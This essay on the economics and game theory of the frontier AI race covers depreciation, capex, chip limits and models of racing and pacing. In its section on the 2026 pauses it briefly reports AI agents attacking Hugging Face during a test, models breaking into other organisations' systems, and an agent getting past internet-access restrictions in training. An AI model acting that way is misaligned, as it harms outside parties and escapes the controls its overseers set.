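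Companies spread the cost of equipment such as chips over its expected life, so assuming a longer life raises the profits they report today. Alphabet assumes six years for its servers. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that two or three years would be more realistic, and that the big companies would understate these costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The companies' own estimates moved in opposite directions at the beginning of 2025, when Amazon shortened the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, and Meta lengthened its own to five and a half.

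How long servers are assumed to last makes a large difference to annual costs. Suppose Alphabet spends $200 billion in 2026, 65 percent of it on servers and the rest on data centres that last twenty years. This adds about $25 billion a year to its costs if the servers last six years, and about $47 billion if they last three. The higher figure is more than Google Cloud's current operating profit of about $44 billion a year.

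### The case that demand still exceeds capacity

The optimists can answer some of this with evidence from the rental market. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent part of Colossus 2 and all of the older Colossus 1, a data centre that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had opened in 2024 to train its own models. If chips were worthless after three years, nobody would pay high prices for old ones during a shortage of new ones, since a faster chip does the same work with less electricity. But the shortage raises the price of old chips, so the deal is evidence of their current value and doesn't show what they would fetch in a weaker market.

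Colossus also shows how AI differs from the contests in the models, where losers never get their money back. SpaceXAI built the data centre to beat its rivals and now earns rent from one of them, Anthropic. Companies that can rent out their computers lose less if they fall behind, which reduces the waste from a race but also encourages them to build more. The rent lasts only while another company wants the computers, and from early 2027 Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice.

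Customers outside the industry are also spending more. In October 2026 a quarter of American businesses used AI, up from 13 percent a year earlier. Nearly 12,000 organisations were spending at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, compared with fewer than 1,000 the year before. Spending by these customers is much better evidence of demand than a developer's spending of its investors' money.

Anthropic can also pay for a while even if its growth slows. Mowshowitz reports that it had $131 billion on hand before it listed its shares on 19 November, and Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026) says the listing raised another $81.3 billion. Together these would cover the $103 billion a year for about two years. Investors valued the company at $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day, though they were also enthusiastic about telecommunications companies in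 1999, shortly before those shares crashed.

There is little sign that data centres are standing empty in 2026, whereas much of the optical cable laid during WorldCom's boom went unused. It is less clear whether customers will pay enough, for long enough, to cover the cost of what the companies are building for 2028 and 2030. AI shares dropped sharply in early November 2026, but that doesn't settle the question, because Mint attributes the drop mainly to American elections that made limits on data centres more likely.

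Given what they could know, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft don't appear to have overinvested so far. Their cloud businesses are growing quickly and were short of capacity after two years of building. Their plans for 2027 are riskier, because they will need to borrow more and depend heavily on a few developers that may not be able to pay. Meta's investment is more doubtful than that of the other three. Meta says its Muse model is expensive to run and will be profitable once the company has cut that cost more than tenfold and found enough revenue. Much of OpenAI's and Anthropic's research spending makes sense for each only if it stays ahead of the other, so joint overinvestment is more likely in their research than in the data centres that serve businesses.

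## Features of frontier AI that strengthen or weaken the response

A company or government that takes a rival's announcement seriously may still be unable to do much more research. Besides money, frontier AI needs advanced chips and the electricity to run them, and chips and electricity are scarce.

### What extra money can buy

Even Microsoft has run into these limits. In late 2025 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his biggest problem was power, and that he might end up with chips in stock that he couldn't plug in.

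When the supply of chips is fixed, a spending race mostly raises their price. Suppose that 100 chips are for sale and two laboratories each have a budget of 50, so each buys 50 chips at a price of 1. If an announcement leads both to double their budgets, each still gets 50 chips, but at a price of 2. Together they pay the chip maker 100 more for the same amount of research. High prices encourage manufacturers to build more factories, so the limit on supply loosens after a few years.

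Chinese companies face a tighter limit. Since October 2022 the American government has restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but that the ban on advanced chips was. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip from an earlier generation, but Nvidia still assumed no data-centre revenue from China in its August 2026 sales forecast. The controls also have a large gap, because they prevent direct sales of the best chips to Chinese companies but don't stop those companies from using such chips remotely, as LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* points out.

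When China can't buy Nvidia's chips, it can spend the money on making its own. In May 2024 it started the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), more than a hundred times the cost of its earlier national AI megaproject. The third phase predates Stargate, and export controls are a much more likely cause than any American research programme. Such spending takes time to produce results. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of the controls, estimated in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. He was defending his own policy, so he had some reason to favour a low figure.

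If an American announcement alarms Chinese leaders, much of the money they spend in response is likely to go into chip factories. Counting that money as AI research would overstate how much the announcement increased research spending. The money may be well spent even if the alarm is exaggerated, because the factories protect China against further sanctions and supply other industries.

Chinese companies are spending less on data centres than American ones. In February 2025 Alibaba announced 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) for cloud computing and AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Meta alone spent $35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Finance.ua's report on the companies' results, *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

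### How long a lead lasts

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses the "decisive strategic advantage" that some supporters of a race to AGI expect the winner to gain, meaning the ability to get its way in every area of power and to keep that position indefinitely. A government that believed this would value winning so highly that almost any budget could seem justified.

Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is possible, because the leading country would still have to protect itself from nuclear retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon shares this doubt in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that an attacker could never rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions, and that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off networks.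 But Karl Mueller, another contributor, warns that leaders will act on their beliefs about AI even if those beliefs are wrong.

Commercial leads are short. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones. If a company could charge for an exclusive ability for four months instead of a year, its prize would be about a third as large. In Tullock's contest, two equal rivals would then each spend about a third as much.

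However, the four-month figure probably understates the value of a lead. Tests don't measure everything customers pay for, and a company that keeps releasing better models can renew its lead. Anthropic could hardly have earned its wide margins if free models had been good substitutes for its own.

A short lag also keeps followers in the race, because the discouragement effect is weak when they are close behind. Fast catch-up should calm a government that sees AI as an ordinary industry. But it would alarm anyone who expects a single breakthrough to give a decisive advantage, since several rivals would be close enough to win and four months might be all the winner needed.

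### When acceleration pays

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, show how the decision to accelerate depends on the value of coming second. Each of two countries chooses a normal pace or a faster one that gives less attention to safety. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both bear a cost c for the added danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while the other accelerates wins with probability x, which is less than half. Accelerating alone pays when

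(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose A is 100, x is 0.3 and c is 10. If coming second is worth only 20, the left side is 16, which is more than c, so each country accelerates whatever the other does. Each can then expect 50, compared with 60 if both had kept to the normal pace. If the follower can soon copy the leader, coming second might be worth 80. The left side then falls to 4, and neither country gains by accelerating alone.

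But even in the second case, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too. A believable announcement could therefore start a race that neither country wants, lowering each country's expected payoff from 90 to 80. This assumes that the second country to accelerate adds no danger. If it added 5 to the loss, a country whose rival accelerated would do slightly better to keep to its normal pace.

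In a longer version of the model, the countries also earn money from ordinary AI while they wait for AGI. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p. A country earns C if both keep to the normal pace and F if it alone accelerates. When each country has to choose one pace and stick to it, the normal pace is stable if

((1 − p)/p) · [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

In the first example, the term in square brackets equals 6. If AGI has a one in ten chance of arriving each round, the normal pace is stable as long as a country that rushes loses more than about 0.7 a round in ordinary business. If the chance is one in two, the loss has to be more than 6. An announcement that AGI is close can therefore make restraint harder even if it doesn't change what anyone thinks AGI is worth.

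Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the second country might have an advantage, which would reverse many of these incentives. The countries in their model also choose how careful to be, not how much to spend, so the model is better evidence about rushed research than about large budgets.

### What rivals can see

Large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of the biggest from satellite images and building permits, and a foreign intelligence agency can presumably do at least as well. But nobody can tell from a satellite image whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Outsiders also can't know about a model that a company uses only internally unless the company tells them.

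Rivals can see each other's buildings and most expensive equipment much more easily than their research results, including failed experiments. This probably encourages them to match each other's capacity.

Experts disagree about whether more openness would be enough. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of uncertainty before AGI is the main danger, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and that a faster race would make this worse. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that civilian and military AI are so similar that inspectors could tell them apart only by examining a country's military and economic secrets.

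Fudenberg and Koh model a race with a shared risk of disaster to show what rivals would gain from seeing each other stop. Each firm develops its technology at a constant speed until the firm stops permanently. Its profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. A disaster would end both firms' profits. The risk depends on how far the leader has advanced and lasts until both firms have stopped.

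While the two are level, a firm has reason to continue as long as its profit would grow at a faster percentage rate than the hazard, meaning the chance of disaster per unit of time. In one of their examples, that reason runs out at time

T = (1/κ) · ln((β + γ/2)/λ₀)

Here λ₀ is the initial hazard and κ is how fast it grows. The parameter β measures how much profit rises from better technology alone, and γ measures how much a firm's market share depends on being ahead. With Fudenberg and Koh's values of 0.2 for λ₀, 0.4 for κ and 0.3 for β, T rises from about 1.0 when γ is 0 to about 3.5 when γ is 1.

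If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past T. A firm left alone at that point would want to stop, so each knows that it can end the race by stopping. Prompt observation therefore limits the race, but both firms can still go far if the winner gains a large advantage.

### Delay and distrust

If a firm notices only after a delay that its rival has stopped, stopping first is less attractive, because the firm still racing gets further ahead in the meantime and the danger continues. With a long enough delay, it becomes an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster strikes. With a shorter delay, they always stop eventually, though they may go past T because each would like the other to stop first.

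In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, endless racing becomes an equilibrium only if the information delay averages more than 15 periods. This limit is very generous, since a race in the example would end in disaster after one period on average. Firms that trust each other to be rational can therefore avoid endless racing even when information arrives slowly.

Distrust changes this. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that the other is rational, and that an irrational rival will never stop. The table uses the same numbers to show what two rational firms might do in that case.

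| Average delay in noticing a stop | What two rational firms might do |
|---|---|
| 3 periods | both stop at once, or both race until disaster |
| 1 period | both race until disaster |
| half a period | one stops first and the other follows, though a race to disaster is still possible |

Overinvestment gets worse when the delay in learning that a rival has stopped falls from three periods to one, because firms lose less by waiting. Each firm would rather continue until it sees that the other has really stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping first is worthwhile only when news travels even faster, because a rational rival will then follow soon enough.

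With these numbers, this bad middle range disappears once each firm thinks the other is more than about 12 percent likely to be rational. If that likelihood is below about 5 percent, both race to disaster no matter how quickly they can detect a stop. So little trust is enough only because survival in this example is worth more than eight times as much as racing. If survival were worth less relative to racing, the firms would need to trust each other more.

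Armstrong and colleagues found that publishing capabilities can make a race more dangerous, because teams that know they are close take more risks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms instead learn whether their rival has stopped, while they still have time to react.

### Agreeing on a pace

Companies can also slow down without stopping for good. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026), each firm can change its speed at any time, up to a maximum of 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm is ahead of safety research. "Pacing" means that neither firm gets ahead of safety research. α measures how fast a firm's profit rises with its own progress, and β measures how fast it falls with its rival's.

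Faster safety research makes restraint easier, because a firm gives up less growth by waiting for it. If the hazard of racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, firms that start level with safety research can't keep to a safe pace. If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable but an unconditional race isn't. Between these limits, both are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. When α is 2 and β is 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1 if g is 0.5, but only 0.1 and 0.2 if g is 0.9.

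The paper then adds a lag between building a model and releasing it. During the lag a firm can race in secret, and by the time its rival finds out, it has a lead the rival can't erase. With α, β and g as in the first example, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing holds for lags of up to about 0.6 periods. With a hazard of 0.7, it holds only for lags under about 0.2. Firms that see less danger therefore need to know more about each other's unreleased models to sustain pacing.

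Outside evaluators working inside a company could shorten this lag by reporting on models before release. Racing remains an equilibrium however short the lag is, though, so evaluators can make an agreement possible but cannot guarantee one. They would not help if the companies thought the hazard was below the lower limit.

### The pauses and pledges of 2026

AI companies slowed some of their work several times in 2026, mostly because of accidents. In July OpenAI discovered that during a test its AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. On 18 August it said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after its models broke into other organisations' systems. In late September an OpenAI agent got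 past restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then announced a broader pause for its most capable models, and Reuters reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay directed at rivals. He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. The evaluators were the only part Anthropic committed to without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk also supported pacing, and 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement about it in July. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that companies didn't need to slow down together.

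None of this had a visible effect on spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft broadly kept to their 2026 plans in October (Love and Soper, *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth*, 2026). The four spent $207 billion in the third quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier, and planned to spend another $232 billion in the fourth (Business Standard, *AI capex boom*, 2026). SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, planned to spend $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027 (Finance.ua). Anthropic itself raised more money by listing its shares in November.

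A competitor could find no proof of restraint in these budgets, but they don't show that the executives were insincere. The executives had promised to admit evaluators but hadn't promised to buy fewer chips, and they had ordered much of the equipment long before September.

The pauses are a poor test of whether rivals take advantage of restraint. They lasted only weeks or months and covered only part of the companies' work, and competitors couldn't have known when the pauses would end. Annual budgets were unlikely to change in response.

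### Whether restraint invites a rival to catch up

In Tullock's contest, a rival's response to a budget cut depends on how far apart the two are. A cut by the leader encourages a weaker rival to catch up, but the rival's increase offsets only part of the cut. With a prize of 100, a rival facing a budget of 64 should spend 16. If the larger spender cuts its budget to 36, the rival should increase its own to 24 because it now has a better chance of winning, and total spending falls from 80 to 60. If two equal rivals each spend 25 and one cuts its budget to 16, the other should hardly react, reducing its spending only to 24.

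*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar danger when states can only pause or race. In its model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of experts. If the states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause. But in some cases the leader pauses because it has a good chance of winning anyway, while the follower races because this is its best chance to overtake. A smaller advantage for the winner makes pausing more attractive. Greater certainty that superintelligence is possible can make racing more attractive, so a confident programme announcement could undermine a pause even if it revealed nothing about the announcer's budget. The paper is a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed.

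Roussel and colleagues also repeat a misdated example that critics use to show that rivals exploit restraint. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, supposedly announced a $53 billion plan to build superintelligence shortly after prominent scientists called for a ban on developing it in October 2025. Alibaba had in fact announced the money in February, and Wu had described his path to superintelligence in September. The scientists' statement also bound no company or government, so it would have given Alibaba no new opening to exploit.

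A leader might do better to promise not to misuse its lead than to promise to go slowly. Patell and Guest consider how the United States could assure other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. If winning were worth 100 to a rival, and fear of domination accounted for 40 of that, a fully believable promise would reduce the prize to 60. Even if the leader still spent 25, the rival should then spend about 14 instead of 25.

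Such a promise is hard to believe. A country might keep it while weak and break it once nobody can punish it, or it might elect a new government with different aims. Patell and Guest think other countries might need less reassurance if they already doubted that a decisive advantage was possible, or that the United States would want to use it.
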